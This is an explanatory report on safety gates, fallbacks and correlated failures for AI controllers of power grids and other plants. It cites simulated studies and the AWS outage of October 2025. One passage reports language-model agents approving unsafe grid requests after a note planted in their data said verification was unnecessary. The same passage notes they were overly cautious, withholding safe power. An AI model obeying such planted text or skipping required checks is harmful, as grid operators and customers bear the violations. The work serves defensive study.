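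h = 10 − level − v² ÷ 2a

Finding such a function is easy for a tank but often very difficult for a network with thousands of lines. When several limits apply at once, the filter usually has to solve a small optimisation problem at each step to find the permitted action closest to the AI's request. Mehmood and colleagues warn that at some step this problem may have no solution, or the software may fail to find one. The filter therefore needs a fallback.

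### Shields and predictive filters

Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues developed shielding for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). A shield suits systems that engineers can describe with a limited number of states, and rules about order or timing, such as "once the valve opens, it must stay open for two steps". Before the system runs, software builds the shield by working backwards from the forbidden states, assuming that the surroundings always respond in the worst possible way.

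Suppose a tank's level is always a whole number of metres and must not exceed 10. An open valve raises it by 1 or 2 metres each step, and the two-step rule applies. If the valve opens at 7 metres, the level could rise to 9 and then 11, so the shield forbids opening the valve at 7 or above. At 6 metres, the worst case is 8 and then 10, which is allowed. A one-step check would have allowed the valve to open at 7 or 8 metres.

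A shield can go before the AI and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it and replace unsafe choices. It can also operate during training, when the AI tries many bad actions. However, the number of possible states grows very fast with the number of quantities in the plant. A plant with 20 quantities, each divided into ten levels, has 10²⁰ states, so engineers have to make a simplified model of the plant before they can build a shield. The shield's guarantee then depends on whether the model leaves out anything that matters.

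At each step while the plant is running, a predictive safety filter searches for a sequence of commands that keeps the plant within its limits and leaves it in a state from which it can stay safe. The filter picks the qualifying sequence whose first command is closest to the one the AI requested. If it finds none, it continues with the previous sequence. The black-box Simplex design also stores a fallback sequence, but it accepts or rejects the AI's command without adjusting it.

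The tank with the slow valve shows the difference. The level is 8.9 metres and rising at 0.4 metres a minute, and the AI's command would leave the valve alone for another minute. The level would then reach 9.3 metres, and the braking distance of 0.8 metres would take it to 10.1. Simplex would hand control to the fallback. A predictive filter would slow the rise just enough, by about 0.023 metres a minute over the next minute, which is less than a quarter of the slowing the valve can produce. After that minute the level would be 9.289 metres and the braking distance 0.711 metres, which add up to exactly 10.

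| Method | What happens to an unsafe action | Main work in advance | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The fallback takes over | Verify a fallback and map its recoverable region | Few complex plants have a fallback that engineers can verify |
| Black-box Simplex | A stored sequence takes over | Build a model and find a condition that can last | Each check takes time |
| Barrier function | The filter changes the action as little as possible | Find a suitable h | Hard to find for large or slow-reacting systems |
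| Shield | The shield removes or replaces the action | Compute the safe actions for every state | The number of states |
| Predictive filter | The filter changes the action as little as possible | Build a model and a safe end condition | Needs a new optimisation at each step |

### A two-stage check for grid frequency

In *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, Shamseldein (2026) applied these ideas to power grids by testing an AI that would do the work of automatic generation control. The AI is a Decision Transformer, which is built like a language model but predicts control actions instead of words. It reads about 700 measurements from each of the last 32 steps (3.2 seconds) and proposes changes to the output of 48 generators. It learned from 12 hours of simulated operation under a conventional PID controller, to which Shamseldein had added random variations.

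Every proposal has to pass two checks. The first deals with ramps, voltages and line flows. It limits changes in generation to 300 megawatts per tenth of a second, requires voltages within 5 per cent of normal, and predicts the flow on each line:

new flow = measured flow + H × change in generation

H contains the share of each generator's extra output that would flow through each line. Suppose a line carries 550 megawatts, its emergency limit is 600 megawatts, and 30 per cent of any extra output from a power station would flow through it. If the AI proposes raising that station's output by 200 megawatts, the line would carry 550 + 0.3 × 200 = 610 megawatts, so the check rejects the proposal.

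The second check predicts the frequency for the next second, treating all 48 generators as one large machine. If ΔP is the imbalance as a share of generating capacity and M is the inertia constant in seconds, the frequency initially changes at a rate of about:

60 × ΔP ÷ 2M hertz per second

In the test grid, M was about 3.1, so a sudden shortage of 5 per cent would make the frequency fall at 0.48 hertz per second. The check rejects any proposal that would make the frequency fall faster than 0.5 hertz per second or drop to 59.4 hertz, where automatic equipment starts to disconnect customers. If either check fails, the conventional PID controller sets the generators for that step. The cycle takes about 10 milliseconds.

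Shamseldein used a simplified 140-node model of the grid in the north-eastern United States and neighbouring regions. He cut the inertia of the 14 largest generators to a tenth to imitate a grid with many wind farms. In 22 runs of 40 seconds each, the fallback took over in 0.78 per cent of steps. The AI reduced the accumulated area control error by more than 99 per cent compared with the PID controller, but Shamseldein calls that figure potentially misleading because the PID controller's error was already close to zero. The simulation also forced supply and demand to balance at every step, which kept the frequency near 60 hertz under both controllers. The runs are therefore weak evidence of how well the AI would manage a real shortage.

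When Shamseldein restored the grid's original inertia, the conventional fallback controller took over in 99.9 per cent of steps. More inertia should make a grid easier to control, but the AI had learned on a grid with different inertia, and the checks rejected almost everything it proposed. No limits were broken in the simulation, so the protection worked, but the owner of such a system would have paid for an AI that was almost never used.

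Some dangers would escape both checks. The model merges all generators into one, so it cannot show groups of generators swinging against each other, as those in Iberia and eastern Europe did shortly before the blackout of April 2025. Shamseldein acknowledges this limitation and plans to add a more detailed model. The forecast also covers only one second, while the frequency can take about ten seconds to reach its lowest point after a large loss. Unlike Simplex, the design does not establish that the fallback could recover from the state an approved action leads to. Of 20 tests in which a major line failed, 19 produced no result because the power-flow calculation did not converge. Shamseldein attributes this to the calculation method, not the controller, but line failures are the most familiar kind of grid fault, and they remain almost untested.

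### TwinGridShield

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) presents a safety gate for language-model agents. The agent may propose only four kinds of command: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some customers, or do nothing. The gate first checks that the command has the right form. It then uses a model of the grid to calculate the command's effect, and releases the command only if the grid would stay connected, no line or generator would exceed its limits, and critical customers would keep enough power. Otherwise the gate blocks the command and sends the reasons to a human operator or a separate certified controller.

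Rafy's proof that no released command breaks these rules assumes that every command passes through the gate, that the equipment carries out only released commands, and that the model predicts the relevant quantities exactly.

Rafy tested the TwinGridShield gate on a standard model grid with 14 nodes. In place of a language model under attack, he used a random generator set to choose an unsafe action 84 per cent of the time. In 500 trials it proposed 421 unsafe actions. A check of the commands' format let all of them through, a filter for suspicious phrases let 210 through, and TwinGridShield let none through. But Rafy used the same model to label actions as unsafe and to block them, so this result shows only that the software followed its own rule.

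He then gave the gate inaccurate information. When the demand at each node differed from the gate's figure by up to 20 per cent in either direction, the gate accepted 5.6 per cent of the unsafe actions. When the lines' real ratings were 20 per cent lower than the gate's figures, it accepted 30 per cent. It still accepted 10 per cent when the ratings were only 5 per cent lower. Errors in demand partly cancel out because some are too high and others too low, but the gate's figures for the ratings were all too high. A heatwave can cause the same problem on a real grid by lowering the ratings of many lines at once.

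Doing nothing is also a weak fallback for a grid. If a line is already overloaded and the gate rejects the agent's remedy, the line keeps heating up until somebody else acts. The gate's calculations took less than a millisecond, but the operator who receives the rejected command may need several minutes to act.

### What the protection costs

A margin can compensate for some errors in the model, but it also blocks actions that would have been safe. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) tested gates that decide whether solar plants may increase their output. The voltage had to stay at or below 1.05 times its nominal value. The safe requests in the test would have raised the highest voltage to between 1.04 and 1.0495. A gate with a margin of 0.005 would have to reject every request above 1.045, which is nearly half of them, even if its predictions were perfect. Xia deliberately chose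 requests close to the limit, so a gate in ordinary use would reject fewer. But the rejections would still reduce solar plants' sales on sunny days, when they have the most power to sell.

Needless switching is another problem. Suppose the fallback takes over a tank at 9.2 metres, lowers the level slightly and returns control to the AI, which immediately raises the level again. The two controllers could alternate for hours and wear out the valve. Engineers usually prevent this by setting a lower threshold for the return, say 8.5 metres, so the fallback keeps control for longer. Some switching is harmless. In a simulation of 12 robots, Mehmood and colleagues' decision module overrode the AI ten times, and every robot still reached its target without a collision.

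All these guarantees depend on the model, the measurements and the fallback. Engineers can prove mathematically that a switch follows its rule, but the proof covers the plant only as the model describes it. Xia points out that Simplex and shields both assume that the monitor sees the system's true state, which it does not if a sensor is faulty or an attacker has altered the data. Al-Refai and colleagues surveyed AI agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, computing, and communications, and found little integration of formal proof and runtime monitoring in any of the four fields.

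The fallback also limits how much an owner can gain from the AI. If the AI may take the plant only to states from which the fallback can recover, the plant cannot run in the more profitable states beyond them. The owner loses little where conventional control is nearly as good as the AI, and most where conventional control performs badly, which is also where owners have the most reason to want an AI. Conventional control performs badly on the two valves at Yokkaichi, where the fallback is a person.

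## What if the AI and its safety check are wrong for the same reason?

A safety gate or a fallback controller helps only if it works at the moment when the AI fails. Suppose an AI and its gate each fail once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which they have to respond correctly. If their failures are independent, engineers can multiply to find how often both fail on the same demand:

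1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000

The multiplication that makes a mediocre AI with a mediocre gate look very safe is valid only if the gate is no more likely to fail when the AI has failed than at any other time. If both rely on the same level sensor, for example, they will both fail when it sticks.

### Common-cause failures

A common-cause failure occurs when several supposedly separate safeguards fail for the same reason. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* defines the term to exclude cascades, in which one failure leads to the next. Rausand's *Risk Assessment* adds that a common-cause failure needs a coupling factor as well as a cause. If a flood ruins two pumps in the same basement, the flood is the cause and the shared basement is the coupling factor. Although the owner can't prevent floods, moving one pump upstairs would remove the coupling factor.

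Safety engineers often estimate the effect with a single number, β, the share of each channel's failures that hit all the channels at once. (A channel is one complete safeguard, from its sensor to the device that acts.) If each channel fails with probability p, then for two channels:

chance that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers the shared failures and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p = 1/1,000 and β = 5 per cent:

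0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² = 0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 1 in 20,000

The pair fails some 50 times as often as the simple multiplication suggests, and nearly all of that comes from the first term.

| Share of failures that are common (β) | Two channels both fail | Three channels all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 19,600 | 1 in 20,000 |
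| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |

Adding a third channel cuts the risk of total failure by a factor of 1,000 if the channels fail independently, but hardly at all if 5 per cent of failures are shared (a β of 5 per cent). In the second case, an owner with two channels would do far better to spend the money on separating them. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA presentation, puts the usual share of common-cause failures at about a tenth and points out that redundancy cannot bring the risk of total failure below the risk from common causes.

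Engineers can estimate β for pumps and relays from records of past failures. AI controllers have hardly any such records, so the best evidence comes from experiments with software.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Identical pumps wear out at different times, so engineers have some reason to expect them to fail independently. Software doesn't wear out, and every copy of a program contains the same mistakes. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study, therefore warns against assuming that redundancy works as well for software as for hardware. In the 1970s, Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his colleagues proposed a remedy called N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer.

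In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson (the safety engineer whose later theory of accidents appeared above) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 acceptance tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults everywhere. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

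Twenty-three of the versions were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs, including six that never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as 0. The programmers had not copied these mistakes from their classmates, since the common faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved versions from both universities.

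### The dispute

Avizienis and three of his former students objected that the programs were casual classroom work with too little testing, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six versions, only two of the 82 faults removed before acceptance were identical to each other.

Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their versions failed on average on 0.07 per cent of inputs, against 27 per cent in an earlier UCLA experiment, although the UCLA inputs may have been harder. They also argued that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because two programs can fail on the same input through different mistakes in different places, and a vote then fails too. The UCLA group had not published a statistical test of independence. A NASA team that included John Kelly,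 one of the critics, ran such a test on 20 other programs and also rejected independence.

On the narrow question, then, Knight and Leveson had the better evidence. Their own figures still show that N-version programming helped, and they did not claim it was useless. A single version failed on average on 700 inputs in a million, while a vote among three failed on about 40. The published rates imply that if the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on roughly one input in a million, so it did about 40 times worse than the theory predicted.

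### Why separate programmers make mistakes together

Some inputs are hard for everyone. Dave Eckhardt, who led the NASA team, and his colleague Larry Lee had turned this idea into a formula in 1985. Let h be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on a given input, and let p be the average of h over all inputs. Two separately written versions both fail with probability:

p² + variance of h

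The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose instead that 99 per cent of inputs give nobody any trouble, while each version has a 10 per cent chance of failing on the rest. Then:

p = 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 in 1,000

chance that both fail = 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000

That is 100 times the figure for independent failures, even though the programmers never met, shared no textbook and made their mistakes separately.

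Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later described a more hopeful case, in which two methods tend to fail on different inputs. The second term can then become negative, which makes the pair more reliable than independence would predict. In the example, a second method that was weak on some other 1 per cent of inputs would never fail together with the first. The best check on an AI is therefore one that tends to fail on different inputs from the AI, and this matters more than the number of checks.

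### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

If an owner buys a second AI from another company to check the first, both may still make the same mistakes, because AI companies train their models on much of the same text. The evidence on this from 2025 and 2026 is discouraging.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI. They used five coding-agent systems to run 23 models, and had each model write the program in three languages from the original specification. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. When these programs were run on a million inputs, at least two failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they failed independently. The main fault was again in the geometry. The program had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many versions calculated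 the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Agents from several companies made this mistake, in all three languages.

A vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and much of the gain came from outvoting rare faults. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed only 419 times. But nearly a third of all possible groups failed, averaging about 416 failures each, presumably because two of their three members shared the circle mistake.

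The gain was smaller across 224 other programming problems and 12 models. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that voting delivered 43 to 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and 24 to 27 per cent when all the versions came from one model. Rewording the request made little difference. The failures also coincided more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values the program had to accept. That is a bad sign for a plant, because a safety check matters most in extreme conditions.

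*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, where random choice would give 33 per cent. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

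Two models can give the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict simply because some wrong answers are more tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) accounts for this by measuring how strongly each wrong answer attracted other models. After this adjustment, pairs among the 38 models studied still agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would explain. This excess agreement was about half as large for the pairs whose free-form writing differed most in structure as for the most similar pairs. An owner could therefore compare the structure of two models' writing before relying on one to check the other, though this measure predicts shared failures only weakly.

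The suppliers' names are a less certain guide to whether two models will make the same errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on numerical estimates and found strongly correlated errors, but no clear sign that models of the same family were more alike than others.

A majority vote can do worse than the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting gave no way to identify which models were right.

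Forecasts suffer in the same way. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of models from three companies on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Suppose n forecasts are equally accurate and r is the correlation between their errors. Averaging them multiplies the typical error by:

√(r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

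ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, averages seven models to predict demand. If their errors were independent, averaging would make the typical error 62 per cent smaller. With a correlation of 0.2 the reduction would be 44 per cent, and with 0.77 only 10 per cent. The correlation between ERCOT's models could be quite different from the correlation between language models answering questions about world events.

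All these experiments tested exam answers, estimates, forecasts and short programs. None of the models was running a plant, so the results may not carry over to one. They do show that an owner should not assume two models' errors are independent just because the models come from different companies.

### Many operators with one model

Suppose ten utilities each use an AI that underestimates demand by 500 megawatts on one day in 1,000. If the errors are independent, two or more utilities will err on the same day about once in 61 years. If all ten use the same model with similar data, they may all err together about once in three years, leaving the region short of 5,000 megawatts. Each utility errs equally often on average in both cases, but neighbouring utilities can't help one another if they are all short at once.

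Operators that share a supplier can also fail together in other ways. One faulty update can reach all of them within minutes, as happened with Cloudflare's bot detector, and one data-centre failure can cut them all off from the model. Two products with different brand names may contain the same underlying model, so a buyer who wants diversity has to ask which model each product uses.

Using one AI to approve another AI's actions has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues had some models mark the answers of others. The judges overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. They overrated models from their own company the most.

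### A gate that shares the AI's evidence

Even a gate that uses no AI can make the same mistakes as the AI if it works from the same data. A physics-based gate such as TwinGridShield uses measurements and records to predict what an action will do to the grid, and the AI may have used the same ones. In November 2026, Xia, whose tests of safety margins appeared in the previous section, set out to measure how much sharing data matters.

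The study simulates a feeder, the part of a grid that distributes power to a neighbourhood. This one has 123 nodes and 26 solar plants. The plants have been holding back some of their output, and each request is to let them produce more. A request is safe if granting it pushes no voltage on the feeder above 1.05 times its nominal value. Xia used one simulation to stand in for the real feeder and gave the gates a separate model with imperfect measurements. Xia could then compare each gate's decision with what would have happened on the real feeder. All 1,654 requests were close to the limit.

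The ordinary gate estimates the present voltages from a few grid sensors, data from the solar plants and forecasts of demand. It also tests whether the measurements are consistent with one another. With genuine data, it approved only 3 per cent of unsafe requests and rejected 3 per cent of safe ones. Xia then simulated an attacker who falsified the solar plants' data but kept the measurements plausible as a whole. The gate then approved 95 per cent of the unsafe requests. An AI that relied on the same estimate would have wrongly agreed with the gate.

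Xia's alternative gate adds voltage readings from electricity meters at customers' premises and solar plants, which reach the operator by a different route that the attacker does not control. It checks:

metered voltage + predicted rise ≤ 1.05

Suppose the falsified estimate puts the voltage at 1.030 and the request would raise it by 0.015. The ordinary gate predicts 1.045 and approves the request. If a meter reads 1.042, the new gate starts from that reading, predicts 1.057 and rejects the request. The new gate makes this check at the four points where the request should raise the voltage most. If all four pass, it carries out a quarter or half of the request as a trial and compares the actual rise with the prediction.

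| Gate | Unsafe requests approved with false data | Unsafe requests approved with one wrong record | Safe requests rejected with honest data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| Ordinary, with a margin of 0.5% | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| Ordinary, with a margin of 1% | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Asks the solar plants again | 94% | 41% | 3% |
| Independent meters and a trial step | 3.1% | 12% | 22% |

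Wider margins did poorly because an attacker who knows the margin can falsify the data a little more to compensate. The 1 per cent margin rejected every safe request in the test and still let through 22 per cent of the unsafe ones. Requesting the data from the plants again did not help because the attacker could give the same false answer twice.

The new gate rejected 22 per cent of the safe requests, which is a real drawback for the solar plants. The meter check alone rejected 21 per cent, mostly requests very near the limit. It rejected 56 per cent of the safe requests within 0.25 per cent of the limit, but only about 1 per cent of those between 0.75 and 1 per cent away.

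How the gate uses the meter readings also matters. When Xia added the same four readings to the ordinary gate's estimate, the false data largely outweighed them. Under attack, this gate approved 32 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 8 per cent for the gate that let the readings overrule the estimate. Both gates were set to reject about the same share of safe requests.

### Adapted attacks and wrong records

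Xia then let the attacker adapt to each gate. The first version of the new gate approved 87 per cent of unsafe requests. Its voltage readings were independent, but it still calculated the predicted rise partly from data the attacker could falsify. Xia changed the calculation to start from the operator's own commands, and the figure fell to 20 per cent. Most of the unsafe requests it still approved broke the limit only slightly. It approved 1.7 per cent of the requests that would have taken the voltage above 1.055. The gate that added the readings to the estimate was again far worse, approving 78 per cent of unsafe requests.

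Records can be wrong even without an attack. The feeder has three wires, called phases, and utilities' records sometimes show a solar plant on the wrong one. With such an error, the ordinary gate approved 42 per cent of unsafe requests and the new one 12 per cent. The meters are independent of the solar plants' data, but they help less in this case because the operator uses the same records to look up which wire each meter is on. The trial step caught some of these errors because the voltage did not rise where the model predicted.

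### Language-model agents and a mandatory check

In a second set of trials, three Claude models from Anthropic decided on the requests. They could consult the estimate, the predictions and the meters, and in the first of these trials no gate checked their decisions. The models read the meters in 89 to 100 per cent of cases, although Xia had expected them to trust the false estimate. They made 174 decisions on unsafe requests under false data without causing a violation.

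However, nothing forced the models to check. When Xia added a note to the data saying that verification was unnecessary, Haiku 5.5 approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Sonnet 5.5 approved one after reading meters in the wrong places. Opus 5.5 was not misled. Adding the rules for checking to the models' instructions made no clear difference. Without those rules or a gate, the models caused eight violations, five of them because of a wrong record. A gate outside the models prevented seven of the eight and caused no new ones, but one request with a wrong record still got through. The models were also too cautious, releasing only 68 to 76 per cent of the power that they could safely have released. The gate allowed 96 per cent when a simple program made the requests.

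Xia then offered Haiku and Sonnet the gate as a tool, first as an option and then as a requirement. Given the choice, Haiku used it in 93 per cent of cases and Sonnet in all of them. Requiring the gate did not reduce violations. Haiku committed 10 violations in 164 unsafe cases when the gate was optional and 12 when it was required, and Sonnet committed 11 and 14, differences small enough to be chance. The requirement could not prevent most of these violations because the gate had approved nearly all of them, usually because of a wrong record.

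Making the check mandatory did matter for a program written never to use the gate. That program caused 72 violations when the check was voluntary and none when it was mandatory, although it could not release any power in that case either. A mandatory gate therefore mainly protects against a careless or deceived agent. An owner who expects to replace the model from time to time has good reason to require the check, even if the present model checks everything.

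These results come from one simulated study of one feeder, using tools that Xia designed and one family of language models. The attacker chose from a limited set of strategies, and a more inventive attacker might do better. The exact percentages may not carry over to another grid. The basic result is easier to trust because it follows from how the gates work. A check that uses false data will approve actions that are safe only according to that data.

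### What to keep separate

The check should share as little as possible with the AI, starting with the evidence. It needs at least one measurement from a source that can't fail or be falsified together with the AI's data, and Xia's first gate shows that this applies to every figure in the calculation. A dispatcher who reads the false estimate on a screen is no more independent than the ordinary gate was.

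The check should also use a different method, such as a physical calculation or a fixed limit, because a second language model may have trouble with the same cases. It should come from a different supplier than the AI, be updated at a different time and have a separate power supply. If two relays each fail once in 1,000 demands and share a battery that is dead once in 10,000, both are out of action about once in 9,900 demands, almost always because of the battery. Jones also recommends avoiding shared locations and shared controls.

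Whether a check is independent depends on the threat. Asking the solar plants for a second reading helps if a record might be wrong, but not if someone is falsifying the plants' data. Every added check also brings false alarms. With one meter, Xia's gate approved 19 per cent of unsafe requests under attack and rejected 11 per cent of safe ones. With 16 meters, it approved 0.2 per cent of unsafe requests and rejected 37 per cent of safe ones. Meter readings on request also take minutes, so they can't guard fast actions. An owner can't establish independence by testing when the required reliability is very high, as Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

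The most independent checks are often the simplest. A spring-loaded relief valve on a pressure vessel opens at a set pressure without data, software or electricity, so it has little in common with any AI. An overvoltage relay at a solar plant is nearly as independent, but it protects the plant by disconnecting it from the grid, and in Spain in April 2025 such disconnections raised the voltage on the rest of the grid.

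## How is a failure stopped from spreading, and how is service restored?

Cutting off a faulty part protects the rest of a system only if the rest can keep working without it. Engineers therefore have to decide before anything fails where to divide the system, what will trigger the division and how much load each section can take over. Every method has a drawback during normal operation, usually that it ties up spare capacity or slows the system down.

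### Borders drawn in advance

A cloud company can limit how far a failure spreads by running ten small copies of a service, called cells, instead of one large copy. The cells share nothing, and each serves a tenth of the customers. If a malformed request crashes one cell, the other 90% of customers are unaffected. No device has to detect the fault first, because the cells are always separate.

Cells need more spare capacity, however. Say each cell's load averages 100 units and varies independently of the others, with a standard deviation of 10, and the owner wants a margin of three standard deviations:

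ten separate cells: 10 × 3 × 10 = 300 spare units

one shared pool: 3 × 10 × √10 ≈ 95 spare units

The pool needs less capacity than separate cells because a busy hour for one group of customers is often a quiet hour for another. Cells also don't contain every failure, since a fault in the system that directs customers to their cells affects everyone.

Owners can contain a controller in a similar way by restricting it to one site or one kind of action, with limits enforced outside the model. They have to limit the total change over an hour or a day as well as the size of each command, because an AI that may move a power station's output by 20 megawatts at a time can move it by 200 with ten commands. In an emergency, when large changes may be necessary, these limits force the AI to wait for a person.

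A staged release limits how far a faulty change to software or equipment can spread. The owner installs the change on a few machines, watches them, and then extends it step by step. If errors rise, the owner returns to the previous version, a step called a rollback. A larger or longer trial is more likely to reveal a fault. If a fault appears on one machine in 1,000 each day, a one-day trial on 100 machines has only a 9.5 per cent chance of revealing it (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). A week on 1,000 machines raises the chance to 99.9 per cent, but a week is a long time to wait when the change closes a security hole. Even a long trial will miss a fault that depends on conditions that don't occur during the trial.

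### Islands and load shedding

If a disturbance pulls two parts of a grid out of step, relays can split the grid into islands, ideally along boundaries that planners chose beforehand. Each island has its own power stations and customers. The split keeps the disturbance out of the healthy part, but an island can no longer draw on its neighbours' reserves, and its supply rarely matches its demand.

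Take an island with 1,000 megawatts of demand and 800 of generation, all at full output. The shortage is a quarter of the generating capacity. With an inertia constant of 4 seconds, the formula from the section on safe limits gives a fall in frequency of:

60 × 0.25 ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 1.9 hertz per second

Only load shedding can stop the fall in time, here in blocks of 70 megawatts.

| Frequency | Time since the split | Demand disconnected so far | Remaining shortage |
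|---|---|---|---|
| 60.0 Hz | 0 s | 0 MW | 200 MW |
| 59.4 Hz | 0.32 s | 70 MW | 130 MW |
| 59.2 Hz | 0.48 s | 140 MW | 60 MW |
| 59.0 Hz | 0.84 s | 210 MW | None (10 MW surplus) |

About a fifth of the island's customers lose power without warning so that the others can keep it. The table's figures are for relays and breakers that act instantly. If they took a tenth of a second, the frequency would drop by another 0.19 hertz before the first block disconnected, nearly enough to trigger the second. The blocks must also be using power when they are disconnected. At noon, a neighbourhood with many solar panels may be supplying power instead, and disconnecting it makes the shortage worse.

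Air traffic managers can shed load more gradually. When US control facilities were short of staff in November 2025, the government ordered airlines to cancel some flights at 40 airports. Flightradar24 reports that the cuts were due to rise from 4 to 10 per cent of flights over a week. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped at 6 per cent, reduced the cuts to 3 per cent as staffing improved, and then ended them.

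### Halts, rate limits and delayed retries

A market can stop completely. US exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. They halt it again at 13 per cent and close for the day at 20 per cent. A halt gives people time to check whether a fall has a real cause, but it also prevents those who urgently need cash from selling.

A trading halt may also cause the rush to sell that it is meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced halts that took effect when the market fell by 5 and 7 per cent. On the fourth trading day, the market hit both limits and closed after less than half an hour of trading. Many observers concluded that investors had hurried to sell before the halt, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening.

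A rate limit slows a flow without stopping it. A server might accept 1,000 requests a second and immediately refuse the rest. However, programs whose requests fail usually try again. If software has three layers and each makes three attempts, one click by a user can become 27 requests at the bottom layer (3 × 3 × 3) when that layer is already overloaded. Well-designed programs therefore wait longer after each failure, such as 1, 2, 4 and then 8 seconds. They also add a random delay so that thousands of them don't retry at the same instant. Because of these delays, some users will still be waiting after the service has recovered.

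### The AWS outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, a failure began in Northern Virginia, AWS's most popular region. InfoQ (2025) reported that it affected most AWS services there, and heise online's *AWS Outage* adds that the messaging service Signal was down for hours.

The trouble started with DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's directory, which translates names into the numeric addresses of machines. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two kinds of program keep the directory entries up to date. A Planner regularly produces a plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three Enactors, each in a different group of data centres, apply the plans. Before an Enactor starts, it checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied.

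That night one Enactor was running unusually late and still working through an old plan when a second Enactor applied a much newer one and began to delete outdated plans. At that moment the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and, because its check was out of date, replaced the new plan with its old one. The second Enactor then deleted that old plan, which removed all the addresses. The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair the system by hand.

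Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which process acts first. AWS ran three Enactors for resilience, and the fault arose from an interaction between two of them. Checking the plan's age again at the moment of writing would have blocked the old plan. The Planner and Enactors were conventional automation, and AWS's account does not attribute any part of the failure to AI.

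| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's entry is empty, and new connections fail |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify the cause |
| 1:15 a.m. | Temporary fixes bring back key internal tools |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the directory |
| 4:14 a.m. | New virtual servers still won't start, so engineers limit requests and begin restarts |
| 5:28 a.m. | Virtual servers start again, but many soon lack network settings |
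| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers turn off a safeguard that is removing healthy machines |
| 1:50 p.m. | Virtual servers start normally |
| 2:20 p.m. | The main disruption ends, though some data warehouses stay down until the next morning |

The failure was only partly contained. Virtual servers that were already running kept running, and customers with copies of their databases in other regions could still use those copies. But Redshift, Amazon's data-warehouse service, relied on a sign-in service in Virginia to check certain users, so some of its customers in every region were locked out for an hour and a half.

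### Failures that outlast their cause

The directory was wrong for 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted nearly 12 hours more. Much of the delay came from a program that manages Amazon's physical servers. For each server, the program keeps a record called a lease, which it renews every few minutes. It starts new virtual servers only on machines with a valid lease. Renewals depend on DynamoDB, so leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the program had so many leases to re-establish that attempts timed out before they finished. Each timeout added another attempt to the queue, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

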